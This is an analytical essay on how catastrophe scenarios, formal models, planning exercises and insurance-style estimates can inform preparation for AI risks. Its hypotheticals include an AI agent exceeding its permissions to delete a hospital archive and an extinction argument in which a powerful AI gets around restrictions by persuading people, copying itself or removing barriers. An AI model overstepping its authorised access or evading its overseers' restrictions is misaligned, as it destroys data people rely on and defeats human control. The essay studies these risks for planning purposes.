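The health-service story is easy to imagine, and a reader who doesn't know how her own hospital stores its records can't rule it out there. But suppose the hospital's agent can open only a folder of duplicates, two administrators have to approve any deletion from the main archive, and a full copy is kept on tapes in a locked room. The agent couldn't destroy the archive in these or similar circumstances, so the story isn't a real possibility at that hospital. It could happen at another hospital where the agent has an administrator's password and there are no tapes. The attack on Hugging Face has already shown that agents sometimes go beyond what they are authorised to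 do.

Nobody knows enough about the mechanisms in a story about superintelligence to show how the catastrophe could happen or to rule it out. Katzav would call this ignorance and distinguish it from possibility. That is reasonable, but a danger may exist long before anyone knows enough for it to pass his test. By his account, climate scientists accepted that greenhouse gas emissions could delay the next ice age only after fairly detailed models had produced such a delay, because simpler models were not enough. If the delay is real, emissions were already causing it when only the simpler models existed. Planners can still use the test to judge when they know enough to act on a possibility.

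Some philosophers think climate researchers should keep using probabilities. According to Katzav, Dethier (2023) objects in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* that a simplified model needn't be unreliable, so critics have to give specific reasons for distrusting each one. Katzav replies that the problem goes beyond simplification, because researchers often can't tell what a model's errors mean for its predictions when the model is their main tool for finding out. In models from around 2010, for example, the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a large system of currents, could collapse this century only with about ten times the fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Nobody had a sound way to calculate how much this discrepancy affected the predictions.

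Katzav also warns against becoming more confident in a prediction just because several models agree on it, since the models may share mistakes. This warning applies even more to scenarios. If ten writers who have read the same books all describe an AI takeover, they may have found one possible route to it, but their agreement is hardly evidence that the route is likely.

### Can imagining something justify believing it?

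Philosophers have long doubted that people can learn about the actual world by imagining things. Wittgenstein thought that mental images can't teach us about the world because they are subject to the will. In *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, Myers surveys the debate and sides with the "optimists", who hold that imagining can sometimes justify a belief. Someone buying theatre tickets may choose sensibly by imagining the view from several seats.

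"Pessimists" object that people can imagine whatever they like, whether or not it matches the world. Myers replies that people also choose what to reason about, and that their conclusions are only as good as their starting beliefs. Yet nobody infers from this, Myers argues, that reasoning can't justify anything.

A more practical objection is that people imagine badly. When asked about an object leaving a curved tube, they tend to imagine it continuing along a curve, though it would go straight. Some studies have also found the conjunction fallacy in imagination. But when people judged how far a glass must tilt before water spills, those told to imagine the tilting were more accurate. People also make fewer errors in familiar settings, and many studies find that they improve with practice. Myers concludes that there is no general answer to how reliable imagination is, because it depends on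 the subject, the setting, and the imaginer's skill and knowledge.

Many optimists think constraints on the imagination matter most. The philosopher Amy Kind proposes that people imagine the world as it is, except for the change they are considering, and let only the logical consequences of that change guide them. Myers adds that the beliefs they rely on must be justified. An administrator who imagines a deletion at her own hospital, with its actual permissions and backup schedule, comes close to meeting these conditions and may discover a real weakness.

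Some philosophers would say she has learned nothing new. Jonathan Egeland gives the example of imagining whether a table will fit through a doorway. He thinks what you know about their shapes and sizes already justifies the answer, and imagining only helps you use that knowledge. Others, including Myers, think imagining can add justification, for instance because a mental image also represents how things are related. Even if Egeland is right, the administrator benefits from imagining the scenario, since she might never have considered the permissions and the backup schedule together. But if he is right, an author who lacks evidence about how advanced AI systems behave can't make up for it by imagining them in more detail.

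Expertise about present systems may not help much either. An engineer who has watched hundreds of agents run into locked folders can probably imagine well what next month's agent will do. But if she imagines a far more capable system, both of Kind's constraints become hard to meet. Her facts are about today's agents, and she doesn't know what follows from the change, because greater ability might alter what a system tries to do as well as how well it does it. She also can't improve with practice, as she did with existing agents, because she has no such system to test her predictions against.

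She may also put too much of herself into the system. Myers cites studies in which people overestimated how similar others are to them, and in which hungry or thirsty people projected those feelings into an imagined scenario. Someone who asks what she would do in an AI system's place could make the same kind of mistake about a mind much less like her own. This is a reason to distrust both vivid stories of takeover and confident claims that an intelligent system would see no point in one.

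### An extinction-level version of Goodhart's law

If imagination is unreliable here, a formal model might do better. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. For example, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list might take patients off it without treating them. Their extinction-level version of the law is that humanity would die out if an AI pursued "virtually any goal specification" to the extreme.

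Kovarik and colleagues consider only a weak form of this law, which assumes an AI that can pursue its goal with unlimited power. They take no position on whether anyone could build such an AI or whether the law is true.

They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. A model that can settle whether Bob's argument works must include the rocket's direction, a moving Moon and the travel time, but it doesn't have to be accurate in every way. A model with a stationary Moon couldn't test his argument. Even these features may not be enough, since the model might still leave out the Moon's diameter.

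The argument for the extinction-level law has four steps, and each step requires something of a model.

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly. | Things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements. | A model with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A badly specified goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, for instance to get resources. | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything. | A virtual conference venue whose parts do nothing |
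| Enough disruption kills everyone. | Some outcome represents human extinction. | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| A powerful enough AI gets around any restriction. | At least one way of getting around restrictions exists. | An imagined model of the Earth in Minecraft |

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues describe a powerful robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody foresaw. A model therefore needs at least one of four features: other agents that react flexibly, a way for the AI to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or possibilities that its designers didn't know about.

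Fifth, researchers must have chosen the model mainly because it represents what they are studying reasonably accurately. Chess is a good model of chess, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous theoretical argument, experts must also be able to find strategies for the AI and prove that they are near-optimal. They can do this for some variants of poker but not for the real world.

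Each condition seems to make a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex for anyone to analyse. The alternative is to experiment, but that might require building more and more powerful AI systems, which would increase any danger. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that any process by which AI could cause human extinction might be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

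The word "might" matters because Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that every suitable model is too complex. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, and somebody might find a similar shortcut here. Kovarik and colleagues also accept that researchers may be able to divide the question into smaller problems and study each with a manageable model.

### What this means for informal scenarios

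A written scenario can easily include people, extinction and an AI that copies itself. But nobody can work out an AI's best strategy from a few pages of prose, so the author uses their own judgement to choose what the AI does. The same difficulty makes formal models hard to analyse. An author can also break the first condition without noticing. In the phrase "the system decides to harm people", for example, harm is a basic element of the story, just like the action labelled "harm" in the table.

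The difficulty of building a formal model doesn't make stories better evidence. It doesn't support the sceptics' case either, because neither the lack of a formal proof nor thin experimental evidence is a sign of safety.

Researchers can still study more limited scenarios. The agent in the health-service story has only ordinary abilities, and they can run it on a copy of the archive. No outcome in that story represents extinction, so they can't use it to test the extinction-level law as a whole. But they can study one part of the argument, because an agent's permissions may be settings on the same computer system it works on, much as the chalk is on the robot's floor. Experiments can show whether today's agents change permission settings that get in their way.

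## What scenario work does to planners

Under the planning standard, a scenario can succeed without coming true. Shell is the usual example in favour of this standard. Researchers have also run experiments on how scenarios affect people's judgement, with mixed results.

### How Shell's planners changed their aim

Pierre Wack was head of planning at Shell's French company before he joined the group's planners (Harvard Business Review, 2013). In France in 1970, he tried scenarios that combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four resulting futures led, by his own account, only to simplistic and conflicting strategies. Shell's first scenarios for the whole group covered a wide range and were internally consistent, but the top managers who saw them couldn't think of anything to do with them.

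Wack and his colleagues then looked for parts of the future that were already settled. He compares this to knowing that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, and therefore that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and further downstream a few days later. For oil, the planners asked how much each exporting country had and how much income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the income. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more, but it would soon earn more than it could use, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. The planners concluded that producers would hold back supply and that prices would rise steeply.

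In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. One described the oil disruption they expected around 1975. The other showed managers what they would have to believe to expect business as usual. In a scenario nicknamed "three miracles", oil companies found huge reserves in every region at once, every exporter pumped as much as its customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supply. The presentation impressed top management, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it.

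Wack concluded from this disappointment that managers make decisions within a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that scenarios that leave it unchanged are "like water on a stone". The planners now tried to change what managers took for granted, whereas previously they had tried to write a document that would look good when later compared with events. In 1973 they told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and the refiners that refining would become a low-growth industry. They also worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the disruption came five or fifteen years late.

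The oil embargo began that October, and Shell's response drew other companies' attention to scenario planning. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American firms reported using it. But Shell's experience is weaker evidence for the planning standard than it seems. Wack admits that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the scenarios alone did not persuade everyone. The scenarios were also largely right. The planners misjudged the date by about two years, but they had worked out which countries would restrict supply and why. The success of a well-researched scenario that nearly came true doesn't show that a false one would have helped as much.

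### Mental models and abilities

Scenario work may improve people's mental models, so that they notice signs they would have missed or drop an assumption they had never questioned. It may also give them abilities, such as deciding quickly, coordinating with others and improvising when a plan fails. People may gain one of these benefits without the other. A hospital team may know how an agent could destroy the archive and still spend the first morning of the incident arguing about who is allowed to switch the agent off. Another team that has never thought about agents may handle the same incident well because it has practised for floods.

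Wack claimed some of both for Shell. Its managers from Finland to New Zealand knew that the planners' term "the rapids" meant the coming turbulence, so they could adapt to it in their own countries without waiting for instructions from the centre.

Vogt (2026), a philosopher, draws a similar distinction in *Deliberative Imagination*. People use "diagnostic imagination" to get clear about their present situation and "imaginative anticipation" to rehearse what they think lies ahead. Her example of the first is a woman who, after a day of rain, imagines frogs on her dark patio and walks carefully to avoid stepping on one. The woman's caution makes sense whether or not a frog is in her path. Defenders of the planning standard would say the same about caution prompted by a catastrophe scenario that never comes true.

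### The pragmatist defence

Oliver (2023) defends the planning standard in *Scenario planning*, a reflection on sixteen years of research, practice and executive training. He thinks academics should give up some methodological rigour to get results that an organisation can use. He would judge scenario work by whether people carry out the ideas it produces and whether those ideas influence policy, strategy or practice. He traces this approach to the philosopher John Dewey, who looked for knowledge in action.

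Oliver's preferred method began as a teaching aid at Harvard Business School. Participants list the forces that make their future uncertain, pick the two most uncertain, and draw a grid of four scenarios. They then choose strategies for each scenario and early warning signs of which one is arriving. Its inventors never submitted the method for peer review, but Oliver considers it "tested in the heat of battle". Wack had started with a similar grid in France, without success, so most of the value probably lies in what participants do after drawing the grid.

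Oliver's test does catch one common failure. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the scenarios as a box-ticking exercise, and only some could point to a concrete change in their investments, business or risk management.

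But an organisation can also act on a bad idea. Administrators who react to the health-service story by banning all automatic deletion have acted on it, but their hospital may soon run out of storage. Oliver could reply that this is a poor outcome and that outcomes are what count. Some pragmatists influenced by the philosopher Richard Rorty go further and hold that, for scenario planners, the future replaces objectivity as the basis for justifying a claim. However, outcomes are very hard to trace back to a planning exercise because so many other things affect them. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) makes this point and instead examines the more basic question of whether scenarios affect expert judgement at all.

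### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Planners often hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993) tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* with MBA students, who chose strategic issues, such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and gave a best estimate and a range for each. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student who had expected a margin of 8 to 12% might now allow for 5 to 15%. The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt even without scenarios.

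Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over a five-decade period. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group may explain the difference, or that the MBA students knew more about their subjects.

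Someone should widen her ranges if the true figure falls outside them far more often than she expects, but if they were already about right, widening them only makes her forecasts less useful.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding what to build for the next thirty years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, who knew the subject and whose advice mattered. Each filled in a questionnaire beforehand, saying whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of organisation. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on the investments with poker chips. Participants filled in the questionnaire again after working with their own scenario, and a third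 time after hearing about all of them.

At the first workshop, held at a state transport department, participants made 343 judgements both before and after the full exercise. They changed 55% of them, but the number they were "highly certain" of only went from 158 to 157. At the second workshop, at an ocean port, participants changed 69% of 285 judgements, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. So the scenarios changed many individual opinions without making the experts less confident as a group.

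When experts at the port changed their judgements after working with a single scenario, the changes mostly fitted that scenario. Of the 62 changed judgements about investments that suited it, 39 had become more favourable, and of the 70 about investments that were wasteful in it, 48 had become less favourable. All the experts were supposed to be advising on the same thirty years, and their scenarios had been assigned at random, so these changes may not show that they learned something about the investments. The experts had also just voted on the investments in front of their group, and some may simply have wanted to be consistent.

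People also tended to keep the opinions they were surest of. About 36% of those changed in each workshop, compared with 56% of all opinions in one workshop and 71% in the other. Part of this difference comes from the measurement, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that a scenario will change a firm conviction.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings.

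| Strategy | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set aside funds for the whole type (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The move towards flexibility is clear, although half the choices were still for the least flexible strategy. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. No one yet knows whether the more flexible choices were better.

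### Experiments on choices

Other researchers have studied how well people decide. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for instance as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* (2023) also relied on a questionnaire. Designers who used scenarios did better on six of seven measures of decision quality, though the effect was small.

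Two experiments recorded what people chose. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, giving some of them scenarios and others forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose a strategy that worked fairly well across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

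*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports on a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked in earlier rounds. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it. The exercise helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy. These players resemble the managers who most need help, since past success is a common reason for sticking with a plan too long.

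It isn't always clear which changes count as improvements. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies tended to make decisions more intuitively. That may help an experienced manager who has to act fast, but it could also make people more vulnerable to the conjunction fallacy.

There are still few such studies. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) counts 23 ways of creating scenarios and notes that researchers have tested few of them. The World Economic Forum (2023) likewise found that "surprisingly little" research had examined the benefits of corporate foresight. Chermack and colleagues write of scenario planning's "proven advantages", but these experiments don't justify that much confidence.

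Some management scholars object to experiments altogether. Henry Mintzberg argued in the 1970s that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues respond that researchers can use conceptual replication, which tests the same claim again with different people and a different task. The claim that scenarios make people less attached to a single plan has passed something like this test. After working with scenarios, transport experts moved towards flexible investments, fishery advisers towards strategies that could survive bad conditions, and players of a business game towards a new strategy. The evidence that scenarios correct overconfidence is much weaker.

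### Imagining an event makes it seem more likely

Scenarios can also distort judgement. In an experiment that the psychologist John Carroll published in 1978, people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more inclined to predict one, even though they had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll attributed this to people judging an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

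Philip Tetlock describes a related effect among specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After he had them work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, they gave the various outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas than among those who relied on one big theory, because the first group found more of the scenarios believable.

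Suppose a hospital's security team estimates a 50% chance that its next big data loss will be caused by floods, 30% by criminals and 20% by AI agents. After a day of working through scenarios, it raises these estimates to 55%, 45% and 40%. They now total 140%, which is impossible if only one of these can cause the next loss. If the team scales the estimates down to total 100%, floods get about 39%, criminals 32% and agents 29%. The ranking hasn't changed, but agents have gained nine points and may now get more of the budget, although nobody has any new evidence about them.

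Schoemaker thinks this kind of error can be useful because people tend to be too confident in the future they expect. A detailed story offsets that overconfidence by making another future seem more probable than it is. That might work for a manager who has never considered a fall in demand. But the two errors may not be the same size, and someone who already worries a great deal about a catastrophe may not need it to seem more probable.

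Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that frightening scenarios lead people to confuse what could happen with what is likely, and they expect this to be a particular problem with AI doomsday stories. They also describe how government officials who commission a scenario about one danger can come to think that danger more likely.

### What an exercise can reveal

An insurer can learn about house fires by counting past ones, but there have been few or no nuclear attacks on cities or smallpox attacks on whole countries to count. In *Enacting Catastrophe* (2008), Stephen Collier uses the term "enactment" for producing knowledge of such rare events by acting them out or simulating them. Planners choose an event, list the people and buildings in its path, estimate how well each would hold up, and add up the damage. Collier traces this practice from American civil defence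 in the Cold War to the models that insurers now use for hurricanes and terrorism.

People can also act out a scenario in their own roles. In 2001, officials in the United States acted out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that policymakers had gaps in their understanding of biological attacks and few options for responding to one. Hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, and state and federal authorities clashed. Most of these lessons would also apply to other diseases.

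The health service could run an exercise of its own in which the organisers announce that several million records are missing. The administrator who can pause the agent believes she needs the medical director's permission, and the director assumes that she has already paused it. The only person who has ever restored a backup is on leave. Staff lists and written procedures wouldn't have revealed these problems, because they show a role for everyone. The misunderstanding about pausing the agent emerges only when the administrator and the director have to act at the same time.

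Anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash studied national preparedness exercises in Israel and argues that they let people practise acting under uncertainty as well as rehearse a scripted future. The scenario starts a series of events, participants respond, and their responses create problems the organisers hadn't planned. This fits the second kind of benefit, since an ability to improvise may carry over to an emergency quite unlike the one in the script.

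An exercise reveals much less about the danger itself. The organisers of the hospital exercise decided that an agent had deleted the records, so the participants can't learn from it whether agents do such things. Even the participants' behaviour is somewhat artificial, because they know that no patient will suffer.

### Exercises about AI

Exercises on AI have the same limits. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide each turn what technology to develop and what policies to adopt. Facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 the facilitators published lessons from 43 games held over four years. They reported that races between the players tended to make the situation unstable and that international cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe.

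These lessons come from watching people play, which is useful for learning how people behave under competitive pressure, for instance whether they keep an agreement when they fear that a rival is ahead. But facilitators and designers decide what a race leads to. If the rules make hurried development dangerous, games in which players hurry will tend to end badly, whatever would happen in reality, and playing 43 games with the same rules doesn't correct a mistake in those rules.

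*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that its writers ran while preparing it. The players' decisions helped the writers judge what governments and companies might do. This is a reasonable use of exercises, but it differs from training the players, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

To find out whether a game improves anyone's abilities, organisers would have to test people on something other than the game. They could divide forty officials at random, have half play the game and give the other half a briefing with the same facts, then put everyone through a different simulated emergency three months later. Observers who didn't know who had played would record how long each team took to find out what was happening and to agree on who was in charge. Asking the players whether they found the day valuable is easier but doesn't show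 whether their abilities improved, since people can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing, or dislike one that later proves useful.

Chermack and colleagues describe a similar case at NASA. In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team of unconventional thinkers wrote three scenarios. Senior managers rejected them at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. But discussion continued about one scenario, in which the centre would link NASA with companies and foreign partners, and this eventually led to new alliances and a new post of chief technologist. Judged by a questionnaire at the end of the retreat, the exercise would have looked like a failure. The study was led by someone who had spent three decades inside NASA, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have changed the managers' minds anyway.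 One-off exercises often have no such lasting effect. Phadnis (2025) writes in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* that many organisations fail to build the lessons into their decisions.

### Can a false scenario be useful?

A scenario can change how people act for the worse. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's argument about nuclear planning. In 1960, 90% of the war scenarios at the RAND Corporation assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged the military to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch and to design its chain of command for speed. Both made an accidental launch more likely. By Wack's criterion, these scenarios succeeded, because they changed how decision-makers saw the world and how they acted.

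A defender of the planning standard can reply that good scenarios must produce *good* habits, so RAND's scenarios fail the standard. That is fair, but planners have to know something about the world to judge which habits are good, so the planning standard still depends on the truth standard. For example, readiness to launch within minutes is a good habit if surprise attacks are likely, but a dangerous one if accidents are likelier.

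Wack would probably have agreed. He says that a manager praised for good judgement really has a mental map that "matches the fundamentals of the real world". Vogt similarly says that someone who imagines a situation to prepare for it should change what she imagines when she learns something new about it. The woman on the patio was right to walk carefully even if there was no frog in her path, but only because frogs do come out after rain, and if she lived where there were no frogs, walking carefully would only slow her down.

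A scenario only has to be right about what its lesson depends on, though. Dark Winter's lesson about hospital beds depended on the real number of beds and on the assumption that some disease could fill them quickly, not on anyone ever attacking with smallpox. Similarly, the hospital's confusion over who can pause the agent is worth fixing if agents ever misbehave for any reason. But if the administrators decide to watch for agents that work at night because the agent in their exercise did, that lesson depends on a made-up detail.

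On this basis, one can defend some false scenarios and reject others. This reasoning is harder to apply to superintelligence, because nobody knows which details the lesson depends on. Officials who practise negotiating with a hostile AI system may be learning a vital skill, or they may be preparing for a kind of system that will never exist and neglecting a kind that will. Montgomery and Nelson think the paperclip story has already led people to neglect more likely dangers, such as a system that deliberately seizes power. Readers who take the paperclips to stand for any badly specified goal can answer that the two dangers overlap.

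Pragmatists who judge scenarios by their later results would wait to see which ones prove useful. An oil company can do that because it can survive a bad year and revise its scenarios afterwards. Planners facing a catastrophe that nobody can undo have to decide beforehand which habits to train, using whatever evidence they have.

Montgomery and Nelson nevertheless think it is better to work with invented scenarios deliberately than to be guided by familiar ones without noticing. Planners who refuse to use scenarios still have a picture of the future, usually one in which things go on much as before. An administrator who dismisses stories about AI agents already has some idea of how her archive might be lost, most likely based on the last thing that went wrong.

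## Scenario sets for finding unforeseen risks and choosing measures

A set of scenarios can be useful even when every scenario is improbable. An estimate of the total probability of a catastrophe includes only the routes the estimator has thought of, so it can leave out a likely one. A varied set of scenarios may reveal such a route. It also shows which measures would help in many futures, so planners can start on them before agreeing on which future to expect.

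British planning for pandemics shows the danger of preparing for a single future. Pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that even the most likely scenario seldom arrives as predicted. They add that the assessment behind the register leaves out new risks more than two years ahead, or that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years.

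### A radioactive car bomb in Atlanta

The US government already makes insurers estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened. In one scenario from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, on a named street corner in Atlanta. The blast, from 100 pounds of TNT, scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over a radius of 200 metres, and a light wind carries some of it about ten kilometres to the north-east. The estimates have to cover damaged property, interrupted business and the medical costs of people working in the area.

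In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same for AI, routinely and on a larger scale. With advanced AI, people may not know which harms to look for. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

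Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. For a health service, a flood in the data centre might belong to the first group and an agent that deletes the archive to the second. Nobody can give an example from the third, because describing an event moves it to the second.

### Adding up the losses

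To describe the cost of catastrophes, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one. X(t) is the total loss up to time t, or the sum of Zᵢ for i from 1 to N(t). If a country's health services had three archive disasters in ten years, which cost $20 million, $50 million and $30 million, then N(10) is 3 and X(10) is $100 million. Multiplying the frequency of 0.3 disasters a year by the average loss of about $33 million gives an expected loss of $10 million a year.

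An imagined catastrophe has no such record, so Carpenter and colleagues would ask people for the frequency and the loss. Each round of their process has four steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost.
3. The agency adds their estimate to the expected losses from events that have already happened.
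4. It publishes the story and the new total, and starts on the next story.

Suppose the underwriters read the health-service story and decide that an agent will destroy an archive somewhere in the country once in fifty years, at a cost of $400 million. That comes to $8 million a year and raises the total from $10 million to $18 million. An analyst who relies on past events would still say $10 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance, which they call π, that she thinks of the agent anyway. If π is 0.25, she will on average include a quarter of the $8 million and arrive at $12 million. For each imagined risk, her estimate falls short of the agency's by

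(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

which here is $6 million a year.

This shortfall is only the difference between two estimates, and the larger one isn't necessarily closer to the truth. If an agent would destroy an archive once in 500 years, the true expected loss is $10.8 million a year. The analyst's estimate is then $1.2 million too high and the agency's is $7.2 million too high, but by the formula, the analyst's estimate is still $6 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues partly assume their conclusion that speculation improves estimates. In their model, someone who doesn't speculate can't estimate imagined risks better than someone who does, and the underwriters' errors average out to zero.

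The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that several attacks may follow the discovery of one weakness, and that damage to power grids can spread to financial markets. They expect their main conclusion to still hold, but the chance of a very bad year could be much higher than the model implies.

Underwriters also need to know whether they are pricing one exact story or all events of its kind. Taken literally, the Atlanta story has a probability of practically zero, because a bomber could choose another corner, hour or city. This doesn't matter in the government's exercise, which mainly asks insurers what they would lose if the bomb went off, but it matters once underwriters also estimate frequency. If they price the exact story, each new story adds almost nothing to the total. If they price all events of that kind, someone has to define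 which events count, or two similar stories will count the same losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues note that categories of catastrophe mustn't overlap for analysts to add them up, but they leave open how much detail underwriters need.

Stories can help a government find ways to prevent a catastrophe even if it doesn't know how likely the catastrophe is. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that each story include at least one turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Security agencies could intervene if the request to the AI system set off an alert, or if someone was monitoring the laboratories that stock the ingredients.

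### Why the writers don't set the price

People who spend weeks writing a catastrophe scenario may come to overrate its probability, as Tetlock's experts did with theirs. Carpenter and colleagues therefore separate writing scenarios from estimating their probability, so that underwriters are free to call a scenario far-fetched.

Carpenter and colleagues explain the danger with a "red line", a level of expected loss at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. One wildly inflated estimate can push the total over the line, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. Sceptical underwriters can prevent this by lowering their frequency estimates as the stories become more extreme. But Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism in their model, and they also assume that the writers and underwriters are independent. They also consider underwriters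 who are as anxious as the writers, in which case an analyst who ignores the scenarios may do better.

Having other people write the scenarios doesn't protect underwriters from being persuaded by detail, either. The forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the scenarios they judged, yet they gave the more detailed ones higher probabilities. An agency could test for this by giving some underwriters the full story and others a bare outline. If those who read the full story gave a higher frequency, the detail would have misled them. Underwriters won't learn to correct such errors from ordinary experience, because imagined catastrophes produce no claims to compare with their estimates.

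### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners who distrust all these estimates still have to decide what to spend money on. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for such cases in the early 2000s. Analysts work out how several possible plans would do across a wide range of futures. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most of these futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they consider most likely. They also agree on signs that would lead them to reconsider.

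Suppose a health service can afford one of three measures. The table shows, with invented numbers, what each of four incidents would cost under each measure, in millions of dollars.

| Incident | Tighter permissions for the agent | Flood barriers | Offline copy of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its scope and deletes records | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| A flood destroys the data centre | 50 | 0 | 10 |
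| Criminals encrypt the archive and its usual backups | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| The agent follows an administrator's bad rule and deletes records | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The offline copy always costs $10 million, because staff have to restore the records slowly, and another measure is better for the first two incidents. Analysts often compare measures by regret, the difference between what a measure costs in a given future and what the best measure would have cost there. Tighter permissions have a regret of $50 million if there is a flood, and so do flood barriers if the agent exceeds its scope. The offline copy's regret is never more than $10 million.

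Probabilities still matter here, but people need to agree on much less. Assuming one of the four incidents will happen, tighter permissions have a lower expected cost than the offline copy only if there is more than an 80% chance that it will be the first one. Two administrators who put that chance at 20% and 70% should therefore both buy the copy.

### Ranking what a government should be able to do

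Mengesha and colleagues apply this approach to AI crises in a pilot study from August 2026. They begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To get variety within each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability involved, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. When several scenarios fit one combination, they take the most severe. Four full sets would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the size of the library as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

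They then list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For every scenario, a rater judges whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. These ratings form a matrix of capabilities and scenarios. To rank the capabilities, a government chooses a rule and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

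| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
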